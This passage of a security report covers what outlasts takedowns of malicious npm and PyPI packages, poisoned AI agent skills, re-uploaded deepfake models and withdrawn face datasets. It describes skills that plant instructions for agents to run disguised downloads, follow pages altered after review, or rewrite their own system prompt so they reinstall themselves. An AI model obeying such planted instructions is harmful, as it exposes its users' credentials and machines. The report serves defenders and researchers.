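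One of the infected packages was posthog-node, a library from the analytics company PostHog. Researchers discovered two malicious versions, 4.18.1 and 5.13.3, on November 24, according to SafeDep's *posthog-node*. PostHog published the library only on npm, but an automated process called mvnpm rebuilds npm packages so that Java developers can install them from Maven Central, the main Java registry. It rebuilt version 4.18.1 as org.mvnpm:posthog-node, with the worm's loader and main program inside, so the malware reached Maven Central without anyone breaking into the registry.

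The security company Socket found the Java copy and confirmed that it contained the same two malicious files as the npm outbreak. By 22:44 UTC on November 25, Maven Central had purged all the copies. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, published its record of the Java copy, *MAL-2025-191470* (2025), nearly six hours later, at 04:39 UTC on November 26. The Java copy needed its own record because it had a different name and was in a different registry, so a tool searching for the npm package by name would have missed it.

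In those six hours, developers who had already installed the Java copy could have learned of it from Socket's announcement, but not from a scanner that relied on OSV. On November 27, GitLab's *GMS-2025-800* (2025) advised them to clear Maven's local package cache, delete their build output folders, return to earlier versions and replace all their credentials.

The last of these steps was urgent for victims of the wider outbreak. The security company GitGuardian found 11,858 distinct passwords, keys and other secrets in files the worm had posted publicly, and 2,298 of them still worked on November 24.

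The process that had made the Java copy also remained in place after the copy was removed. Maven Central said it was working on protections to stop mvnpm from rebuilding npm packages already known to be compromised. The rebuilds continued, and Snyk's *org.mvnpm:posthog-node* lists new versions from April 2026 and a warning about version 4.18.1. Rebuilding services can be designed to account for deletions. *New features* describes how piwheels, which converts PyPI packages for a small computer called the Raspberry Pi, added support for packages and versions that PyPI deletes.

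Maven Central responded quickly, and Socket knew of only one affected Java package. PostHog's library is not specifically an AI component, but a developer who withdraws an AI package from npm may also be unaware that a Java version exists.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that they ran in their release process. The attackers obtained a key for publishing on PyPI and used it to release two malicious versions.

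Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* and LiteLLM's developers give most of the times for March 24 (all UTC):

- At 10:39, the attackers published version 1.82.7, which stole credentials when a program loaded the infected part of the package.
- At 10:52, they published version 1.82.8. Installing it was enough to trigger the theft, as Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explained.
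- At 11:48, the company FutureSearch noticed the malware because a mistake in it made copies of the program multiply until the computer crashed.
- At 12:44, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned".
- At 13:38, PyPI quarantined the whole LiteLLM project, clean versions included.
- At 15:27, PyPI deleted the two malicious versions.
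- At 16:15, the Python advisory database published a warning, which Openwall (2026) circulated.

The attackers themselves closed the GitHub discussion of the incident nearly an hour before the quarantine. Anyone who looked only at its status would have thought the maintainers had considered the problem and dismissed it.

The sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while Integrity360's times imply almost three hours. The longer estimate is more plausible because 40 minutes from the first upload would end at 11:19, before FutureSearch, the first to report the attack to PyPI, had noticed anything. Willison also described the window as "just a few hours".

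A mirror that copies once a day would have had about a 3 percent chance of capturing the first version under the shorter estimate and about 12 percent under the longer one. A mirror on bandersnatch's two-minute sample schedule would have captured both versions under either estimate, unless its operator had filtered them out.

Sources disagree to a lesser extent about how the two versions were removed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported at 20:15 that they had been yanked and that the quarantine was over. If PyPI had only yanked them, users could still have installed them by requesting the exact version. Integrity360 and LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* (2026) both say the versions were deleted, and LiteLLM's developers say the deletion was complete by 16:00.

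Mirrors can also miss PyPI's new signal if a quarantine ends before they next sync. Suppose a daily mirror copied LiteLLM version 1.82.8 at noon on March 24. By its next sync, at noon on March 25, LiteLLM was no longer in quarantine, and the mirror would have found only that two versions had disappeared. If it followed bandersnatch's default behaviour, it would have kept both files. The advisory still explained the disappearance, but the operator would have had to look for it.

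PyPI removed the affected LiteLLM versions within hours, but this did not delete installed copies or the malware's backdoor from users' machines, or recover the credentials stolen from them. LiteLLM's developers published scripts for finding the affected versions in automated build systems, and checksums (short codes that identify a file's exact contents) for versions they had verified. They also checked the last 20 versions for tampering, and an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the result.

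Since July 2026, PyPI has refused to let anyone add files to a release more than 14 days old, as PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains. Similar attacks on the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages had revived discussion of the idea. The rule stops an attacker with a stolen key from adding malicious files to an old version that users trust, though PyPI was not aware of any such attack. It would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers published new versions.

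Shai-Hulud returned several times in 2026 and reached packages made for AI. In May it infected the official npm package for using Mistral AI's models, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. SafeDep reports that the worm also reached PyPI through PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. On May 12 someone published the worm's source code on GitHub. Copies there were removed, but other attackers had already begun using the code, so cleaning up the original packages could no longer end the outbreak.

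The May version also made cleaning up an infected machine riskier. It installed a background program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub key still worked, and deleted the user's personal files if someone had cancelled the key. The program stopped by itself after 24 hours. Users had to remove it before replacing stolen credentials, although replacing them is normally the most urgent step.

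## Malicious skills and plugins after removal

Skills are easier to copy than packages because they are mostly plain text, and anyone who can read one can republish it. Several large skill sites also index folders in GitHub repositories, so one malicious folder can appear on several independently run sites.

After a registry removes a malicious skill, copies can remain in a public backup of the registry, in catalogues that indexed the backup, in forks and on users' machines. A mirror's operator can set it to copy deletions, but forks and installed skills have no such link to the registry.

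A skill can also become harmful without anyone copying or editing it. If its instructions send the agent to a web page, the page's owner can change what the agent reads there after reviewers have approved the skill.

### ClawHub's public backup

OpenClaw keeps a backup of ClawHub's database in an official GitHub repository that anyone can download. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight*, OpenClaw's staff were removing malicious skills from the database in early February 2026, but not from the backup. The backup contained 40 skills, from two accounts, that directed users to the fake "OpenClawCLI" download. Many people were copying the whole repository, including the malicious skills, for their own use. OpenSourceMalware raised the problem with OpenClaw several times, but the skills were still in the backup when it wrote, around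 February 9.

A backup that keeps deleted skills lets OpenClaw restore any that a moderator removed by mistake. It also gives researchers a record of withdrawn skills, and anyone could find all 40 with a single search of the backup. But OpenClaw could have met both needs with a private archive that it opened to researchers on request.

The 39 deleted skills that Trend Micro found in the backup used the same fake download, so they probably overlap heavily with OpenSourceMalware's 40. Trend Micro also found malicious skills from the campaign on the skill sites SkillsMP and skills.sh. It counted more than 2,200 malicious skills across GitHub but did not report how many were copies of skills that a registry had already removed.

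SkillHub, an open-source marketplace for skills, found five malicious skills from ClawHub's backup in its own listings. Its automated review flagged them, according to *Malware Found in AI Agent Skills*, a post by airano on SkillHub's behalf. The skills posed as everyday tools, such as a PDF editor and an automatic updater, and together had about 1,016 downloads. The post doesn't state whether ClawHub had already removed them.

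SkillHub blocked downloads and installation of the five skills and removed them from its search results. It also replaced each skill's page with a warning instead of a "page not found" error. This is better than silent removal, because a user who looks up a skill they already installed learns that it was malicious. However, the warning only reaches people who return to the page. The post explains how to check a machine for the malware, but doesn't mention any attempt to contact the users who made the 1,016 downloads.

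It is unclear whether OpenClaw has since cleaned the backup. One clean-up would not have been enough in February, because new malicious skills kept arriving. The security company Koi first found 341 on ClawHub and had counted 824 by February 16. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 over the same period, so the malicious share fell from about 12 percent to about 8 percent.

A thorough clean-up would also have to remove deleted files from the repository's history. Git, which GitHub uses to track changes, keeps old versions of deleted files unless someone rewrites the history, and airano reports that this repository had more than 90,000 recorded changes. Rewriting the history would not affect complete copies in other people's accounts, such as *haosdent/skills*.

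Catalogues can pick up malicious skills from anywhere on GitHub, not just from a registry's backup. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the security vendor Island, describes more than 800 malicious repositories that posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools. These repositories appeared more than 600 times across public registries and catalogues. Island did not count how many of these listings outlasted a takedown, but a takedown on GitHub could leave hundreds of them for the catalogues' maintainers to find and delete.

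### Malware servers still in use after three months

Vercel had taken the fake OpenClawCLI page offline by February 9, so the 40 skills in the backup pointed to a dead page. The five that SkillHub flagged were more dangerous because their own instructions contained a disguised command that fetched malware directly from the attackers' server.

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found new skills still directing agents to that server more than three months after researchers first exposed it. Unit 42 did not test old copies from the backup, but anyone who ran one that spring might still have received working malware.

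The skill omnicogg, one of those that used the server, had never left ClawHub. The security company JFrog had disclosed it in March, and users could still download it in mid-May, about two months later. ClawHub had added automatic scanning after the February attacks, but omnicogg's author had built the skill so that many scanners would skip the malicious file.

Unit 42 found four other malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. An account published two of them on May 17. They posed as assistants for financial traders and, like the February campaign, falsely claimed that something else had to be installed first. The server and the malware were new, so deleting every old copy would not have stopped these two skills. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other.

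After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned their publishers' accounts. Unit 42 does not state how many of the marketplace's thousands of skills it examined, so its study cannot show how common such skills were. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against them.

### What a removal rate measures

Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026) reported 157 malicious skills to two registries, which eventually removed all of them.

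The team had collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. It used pattern matching, with help from a language model, to pick out 4,287 that looked suspicious. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and access keys, and 762 did something that needed review, such as contacting an undocumented server. Two researchers examined those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. By the time the team submitted its paper, 147 of them had been removed, and the other ten were removed later.

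The removal rate is therefore

listings removed ÷ listings reported = 157 ÷ 157 = 100 percent

This measures how the registries responded to reports, not how many copies survived. Liu and colleagues describe the skills as "removed or deindexed", but both registries mainly index public GitHub repositories, so they can deindex a skill (stop listing it) while the repository and its forks stay online. To measure survival, a researcher would have to list the known copies at the time of the takedown and check later how many still worked.

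The rate also leaves out malicious skills that nobody reported. Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the suspicious skills that their tests had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9 percent of that sample, or about eight skills, were malicious. If the sample was representative, the tests missed about 80 malicious skills, and the 157 removals covered only about two-thirds of the malicious skills among the suspicious ones. The true share may be lower, since most of the sample contained code that the 60-second tests had not triggered.

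A single publisher released 85 of the 157 skills, each of which impersonated a different brand. A registry that removed everything from that publisher would have eliminated more than half the list at once, so the 157 removals are not independent successes.

Liu and colleagues treat the removals as outside confirmation that they classified the skills correctly. The removals are weak evidence of this, even though the registries' maintainers reviewed the reports themselves. A site with 73,000 listings loses almost nothing by deleting one that security researchers call malicious, so it might well delete a harmless skill too. The behaviour that the team recorded in its tests is better evidence. The team is more cautious about what the removals achieved, and notes that some malicious skills had been available for up to three months before anyone reported them.

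The skills.sh campaign that Zenity Labs uncovered also ended with a removal rate of 100 percent. The attacker had copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and Zenity Labs gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2 | The attacker copies Paperclip's whole repository to a look-alike GitHub organisation |
| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still harmless |
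| July 11 | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions, and the skills reach eighth place on the site's daily trending list |
| July 13 | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI, and researchers catch it in under two hours |
| July 20 | The attacker publishes another package, and researchers catch it within an hour |
| August 1 | Zenity Labs notices the skills, which are still trending |
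| August 2 | Vercel and Microsoft remove the skills, their listings and the repositories |

Vercel and Microsoft acted within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but the skills had been malicious for about 22 days by then. A faster response could have shortened the exposure by half a day at most, so earlier detection would have helped far more.

The PyPI package sent stolen passwords to the same internet domain that appeared in the Paperclip skills' setup instructions. Searching GitHub for that domain on July 13 might have led to the skills almost three weeks before Zenity Labs found them. Researchers dealt with both packages quickly, but each alert covered one package on one registry, and the rest of the campaign continued.

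Nobody has published a count of the copies that outlasted the August takedown. Zenity Labs warned that copied instructions "may remain" in other repositories, in catalogues and on users' machines. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* has the subheading "Cleaned up, but not gone", but it repeats Zenity's warning without independently checking it. It also notes that Zenity sells security for AI agents. The warning is plausible, given how skills spread.

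### TrojanPony and its forks

The security company AIR Security found that an attacker began publishing "improved" versions of popular skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in July 2026. The fakes in this campaign, called TrojanPony, worked like the originals but also installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. By November 26 the attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public repositories still contained the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

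IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) breaks the total down into 413 surviving forks of the malicious skills, 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of GTA VI, 20 repositories the attacker had hijacked from a legitimate developer, and three fraudulent AI desktop apps.

These are counts of places where someone could get the malware, not of victims, since forking a repository does not run anything on the user's computer. Bots made 50 forks of the fake game, nearly all of that group, and some of the 413 skill forks may be automated too. But one fork could infect many people, and someone who installed a fake skill without forking it is not counted.

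The figure also doesn't show what share of the copies survived, because AIR counted only the repositories that still carried the malware on that day. The same count would mean that almost all the copies survived if there had once been 420 forks of the skills, but that most had gone if there had been 4,000.

The surviving copies were probably still dangerous. AIR found that the attacker's newest control server was still reachable on November 26, and the malware had 64 backup addresses to try if its main server went offline. Taking down one web page, as Vercel did in February, would not have made the copies safe.

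The 20 hijacked repositories need a different remedy from the forks. The attacker used a stolen access key to add the malware to a real developer's projects, one of which had 3,300 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Deleting those projects would destroy legitimate work, so the developer has to cancel the stolen key and remove the malicious changes, including an automated task that sends the project's passwords to the attacker.

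In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Steffen Zahn reports that one of the fake skills also still had a page on skills.sh on November 29, three days after AIR's report. The page showed passes from three security scanners. Its address contained the name of the deleted account, so its install command may no longer have worked, but Zahn does not mention trying it. The passes could still reassure someone who had found one of the forks.

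The scanners' verdicts were weak evidence in any case, because a pass means only that a scanner found nothing at the time of the scan. Zahn notes that in June 2026 researchers at the security company Trail of Bits bypassed the scanners then built into skills.sh, usually in less than an hour.

AIR sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Zahn's visit to skills.sh supports one part of AIR's report, but the count of 487 comes only from AIR. No sign of a wider clean-up appeared in the following week, and IT之家 still reported the November 26 figures on December 2.

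### Skills and plugins already on users' machines

TrojanPony also came as a Claude Code plugin, which started the malware in the background with administrator rights. The malware then copied itself into a separate Windows folder under the name of a genuine Windows program and set up four scheduled tasks to keep itself running. Taking down such a plugin can therefore do little for people who have already installed it.

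After that, the infection no longer depended on the plugin. Deleting the attacker's GitHub account had no effect on it, and neither would deleting the plugin's folder. The control server was still reachable, so an infected computer could keep receiving new malicious components. AIR therefore advised victims to wipe and reinstall Windows, then use a clean device to change every password and key the computer had held. Nobody has reported how many people installed the plugin.

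Skills have persisted after deletion in similar ways. Unit 42 describes skills from early 2026 that posed as automatic updaters and created a scheduled task that kept the computer in contact with the attackers after the user had removed the skill. In a press release, Zenity (2026) described a skill with instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before every task) so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another skill uninstalled and replaced Claude's own tool for creating skills without notifying the user.

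A user who hears that a skill was malicious therefore needs to know whether its harmful part ever ran. If it did, Zenity Labs recommends treating the computer as compromised. If the skill was only installed, someone should investigate, and should replace any passwords and keys it could reach unless they can rule out that the malware ran. Making this distinction could save a company from wiping hundreds of machines unnecessarily, but it requires records of what each agent did, which home users may not have.

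Activity logs matter more when detection is slow. According to Zenity, one malicious skill went unnoticed for several months and gathered more than 250,000 installs. Not every install necessarily harmed someone, and tracing the actual victims would require logs going back months. By then, an agent may have reused what it read in other work, including new skills that it wrote from poisoned records.

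### Content that changes after review

A registry can only review what exists at the time. If a skill consists of fixed files F and its instructions also send the agent to a web page whose content at time t is C(t), the agent acts on

F + C(t)

A reviewer who checks a skill sees its files and the content of the web page it loads at that time. A user who runs the skill later gets the same files, but with whatever the page contains by then. Comparing the files with the approved version therefore cannot reveal that the page has become malicious since the review.

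AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with its own skill, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR presented the skill as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. It got the skill accepted into a collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars on GitHub, then promoted it with an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

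The skill's instructions sent the agent to a link for setup documentation. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill safe. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script was harmless and collected only the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files.

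AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. There is better evidence for the method than for the scale, because the scanners examined only the files that AIR submitted. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside content are risky, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

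Money-radar, a ClawHub skill in Unit 42's study, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its publisher used it to make money rather than to steal passwords. Each time someone used the skill, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website, with instructions to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. ClawHub deleted money-radar, which stopped new installations from its site, but anyone who had already installed the skill could still receive whatever the publisher chose to recommend.

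The Paperclip skills changed after listing too, but the attacker altered the skills' own files. A registry could catch that by scanning a skill again whenever its files change. Users could also pin a skill, keeping one approved version and refusing updates. Neither measure works against a change to an outside page. Running a skill in an isolated environment, as Zenity's free testing service does, can reveal what the page contains, but only on the day of the test.

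Unit 42 suggests monitoring which servers an agent contacts and comparing them with the skill's documentation, which would expose a skill that contacted an undocumented server. This check would not have flagged AIR's skill, because the link was in the instructions from the start and only the page behind it changed. A stricter registry could require publishers to include all instructions in the skill's files and forbid agents from following setup steps on outside pages. That would rule out some useful skills, such as those that need current documentation, but reviewers would see the same instructions the agent sees.

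Outside content gives responders one advantage, because the company that hosts the page can disable every copy of the skill at once, including forks and installed copies that no registry can reach. Vercel did this in February. The method fails if the malware has backup addresses, as TrojanPony's did, or if the host ignores complaints.

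## Withdrawn models that users upload again

A downloaded model works on its own, unlike a skill that relies on an outside web page. Anyone who has the file can upload it to another site, and some people do so because the first site deleted it.

Better synchronisation would clear malware from an automatic PyPI mirror, but it would not stop someone who knows a model was withdrawn from deliberately uploading it again. The new host can remove the copy, but it has to decide for itself whether the model breaks its rules, which may differ from the old host's.

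The clearest example began in May 2025, when Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people.

### The Civitai ban

Most of the banned models were small add-on files that adjust a general image generator to depict one person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly available files of this kind, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. They examined 2,000 closely and found that 96 percent targeted women, with no indication that the women had consented. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

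Many of these models are made to generate sexual images of people without their consent. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* quotes the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, herself a victim, who wrote that the deeper aim of such images is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women". The abuse also falls heavily on women in public office. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men who appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it. That is about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. These models prolong the harm because anyone who has one can make new images after the victim gets the old ones taken down.

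Civitai's users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord in early May, while the site was under pressure from payment processors. When Civitai announced the ban later that month, it also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

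Civitai promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. The notice let uploaders keep their work, but it also gave the archivists time to copy other people's models, and they sped up their effort after the announcement.

Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter used their list in July to find more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The Discord group had hundreds of members by then and was still collecting models. Some members had shared a program for uploading them to Hugging Face in bulk.

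The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so neither the women depicted nor a moderator would have found them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. Hugging Face could have found exact copies under any name, though not converted ones, by comparing the checksums of its own files with those that Wagner and Cetinic listed for every deleted model.

Hugging Face would still have had to decide whether to delete a copy after finding it. Its policy prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly prohibited models of real people. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire. Unlike Civitai's rule, which depended on whom a model depicted, Hugging Face's depended on the model's purpose, which is hard to judge from a page titled "Test model".

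### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer also found models whose file names stated a pornographic purpose, so Hugging Face did not need a new rule to remove them.

A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Transformer that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report any they found. Transformer sent the company the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By July 24, 2025, Hugging Face had removed only some of them. It had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the collection, and a brief search found many more models from the same accounts.

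Removing only the reported models puts the host at a disadvantage, because an outsider has to find and report each one, while an uploader with the right software can add hundreds at once. Banning the most active accounts would at least make uploaders redo some of the work, though they could still open new accounts.

Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) found that some or all of the content was gone from the accounts it had identified in 2025, although most of the accounts still existed. Hugging Face still hosted many similar models. One user had more than a dozen targeting people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Sharing nonconsensual sexual images was illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, but neither country had a ban in force on distributing tools to make them. The UK had passed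 such a ban but not yet implemented it.

By then, abusers had alternatives to the archived models. Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", AI tools that people use through a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that seven of the nine most popular image-editing Spaces would produce a fake nude of a clothed woman on request. Only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. These tools need only a photograph, so a user can target someone even if no one has ever made a model of that person.

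AI Forensics also ran its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. Of the requests it monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets of 95 percent of these attempts. The sample covers only people who used these Spaces, but AI Forensics had not advertised the Spaces for this purpose.

US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan then asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had removed, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers and said that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

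Hugging Face may not need to scan everything. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a later technical note from AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Faddoul discuss how to detect automatically which tools can produce nonconsensual intimate images. They point out that sexual output alone is not enough evidence, because people also make sexual images consensually, so the test has to check whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable. A host that tested tools this way could act without reading every user's requests. Removing a Space also works better than removing a model file, because people who used the tool in a browser have no copy of it.

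France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French service for reporting illegal online content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. An EU ban on "nudify" apps was due to apply from December 2, 2026, but Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports the objection that a ban on apps misses tools hosted on a model-sharing site. The re-uploaded Civitai models are even less like apps, since they do nothing until someone combines them with an image generator.

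Hugging Face was still removing harmful models selectively in late 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a different kind of harmful model that the company took down in October while leaving up others from the same uploader.

### Repackaged models

Volunteers who aren't trying to preserve a large model also create copies of it when they convert it into smaller formats that run on ordinary computers. They usually do this by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Volunteers upload the smaller version under their own accounts, so it stays there if the original is removed.

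Unlike the Civitai archivists, repackagers may not know that anything is wrong with the original, and some would delete their version if told. A notice from the host could therefore work on repackagers, though it would be useless against people who copied a model because it was removed.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that, in one class of harmful models, other users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times.

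*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on derivatives in general. It uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, and four of its nine authors worked at the company. The study covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day, to reduce the effect of automated software.

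Quantized models accounted for 3.8 percent of downloads in 2024 and 12.2 percent in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received more than 22 percent of recent downloads. This suggests that if a popular model had to be withdrawn, contacting a few repackagers could reach a large share of its users. The figure does not measure how harmful models spread, because these groups work mostly with well-known models.

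Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. For example, one person might train a model further for a new task, and another might then compress the result. Longpre and colleagues report that 7 percent of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. The meaning of this figure is unclear, because the three most common methods in the second round have shares of 7, 5 and 4 percent, which add up to 16 percent. The 7 percent may refer only to longer chains.

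The derivation data also cover only 2,875 models, drawn from the 200 most downloaded in each week. These received about half of all downloads, but an obscure harmful model would probably not be among them. Paid annotators traced each model's origins by hand, because Hugging Face's records often lacked the information. Incident responders would face the same problem with less time. If the middle model in a chain has no record of its source, or has been deleted, they may never connect the last model with the one they withdrew.

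### What removal changes

Despite the re-uploads, Civitai's ban probably removed the only public source of many models. The 5,000 models found on Hugging Face are about a tenth of the 50,000 that Civitai deleted, though the true share could be higher because both figures are minimums and the archivists had not finished. If nobody re-uploaded the model of a particular woman, the ban may have ended new downloads of it.

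The models that did reappear were harder to find. Civitai users could browse them under a "Celebrity" tag, usually listed by the name of the person depicted, but Hugging Face users had to know where to look. That would hardly hinder a committed member of the Discord group, but it could deter someone acting on impulse.

How much this helps depends on what the impulsive user does next. According to Indicator, closing a major deepfake site in 2025 helped limit the spread of fake nudes, but making them was as easy as ever. One widely reported "nudifier" website still had nearly two million visits in October 2025. A person who gives up on finding a model may go there instead, in which case model downloads would fall but the abuse would continue.

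Search results can also outlast a takedown. Shultz found that Google still returned 47 records from a large deepfake site more than a month after the authorities seized its domain. These records were for images rather than models, and a dead link does less harm than a working page, but the seizure has not fully helped a victim whose name still brings up the listing. Shultz also describes how the makers of deepfakes moved out of public view after several such takedowns, so visible activity can fall more than actual use does.

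Counting surviving models is a poor way to estimate use because some models are far more popular than others. If the archivists saved a random tenth of the models, downloads might have dropped by about 90 percent. But if they saved the most popular tenth, and those had received 70 percent of all downloads, the drop could have been as small as 30 percent. Neither 404 Media nor Transformer reported how often people downloaded the re-uploaded copies.

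A researcher could test whether downloads fell after Civitai's ban by comparing downloads of the re-uploaded models with the earlier count by Hawkins and colleagues, which works out at roughly half a million a month. Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads for the past 30 days, so someone with a list of the re-uploads could add them up every month. They would also need to track a similar category of models that Civitai did not ban, in case interest in all such models was rising or falling anyway.

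Even a large drop in downloads would not prove that people were making fewer images, since those who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Reports from victims, and counts of newly posted images of the people whose models Civitai deleted, would measure the harm more directly. The Hugging Face download study cannot show how withdrawals affect downloads, because Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. If Hugging Face released anonymous download totals for the models it has withdrawn, researchers could check whether people moved to the remaining copies or stopped downloading.

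## Withdrawn and poisoned datasets, and the models trained on them

A withdrawn dataset can still cause harm because people may have copies of it, as they do of Civitai's deleted models, and because withdrawal does not change models already trained on it.

Whether surviving copies or trained models are the more serious problem depends on what was wrong with the dataset. Many datasets are withdrawn for legal or ethical reasons, for example because they contain photographs of people who never agreed to be included. Every surviving copy then prolongs the violation, even if nobody trains a model on it. A poisoned dataset is one that somebody has deliberately altered to change the behaviour of models trained on it. A stored copy does no harm by itself, but a model trained on it may misbehave for as long as people use the model.

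### Two face datasets withdrawn in 2019

The founding evidence on withdrawn datasets comes from Princeton University. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined 946 papers to find out how researchers used three well-known datasets of faces and people. The creators of two of them had withdrawn their data in April 2019:

- MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, had about 10 million pictures of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary people. None had been asked for consent.
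- DukeMTMC consisted of video from Duke University's campus, for testing software that follows people from one camera to another.

Journalists and researchers had reported that companies linked to mass surveillance were using two of the datasets. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still available.

The team first listed the papers that cited each dataset or one of its known derivatives, finding 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393 for DukeMTMC. The team then sampled about 20 percent of each list, spread across publication years, and Peng recorded which dataset or model each sampled paper had used.

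Much of the withdrawn data was still easy to get. MS-Celeb-1M was available in full from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, and from the Internet Archive. Five derived datasets still offered its images, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it. The team found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but its two most popular derivatives were still online.

Researchers were also still using the data. The sampled papers from 2020 contained these uses:

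| What the researchers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| Models trained on the data | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

For DukeMTMC, 63 of the 73 uses involved one derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for software that recognises the same person in different footage. Researchers had always preferred the derivatives. The original accounted for only 14 of the 185 uses of DukeMTMC data that the study documented across all years, so withdrawing it removed a file that few researchers needed.

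Nearly half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 were of models trained on it. The most popular was ArcFace, a face recognition model used 13 times in 2020 and only once in all the earlier years of the sample. Someone who downloads such a model may never see the dataset's name, let alone its terms. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found offering models trained on the data, only three passed on that restriction.

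### From the sample to a total

Since the sample covered about a fifth of the papers, a rough estimate of the total for 2020 is

MS-Celeb-1M: 54 ÷ 0.2 = 270 uses

DukeMTMC: 73 ÷ 0.2 = 365 uses

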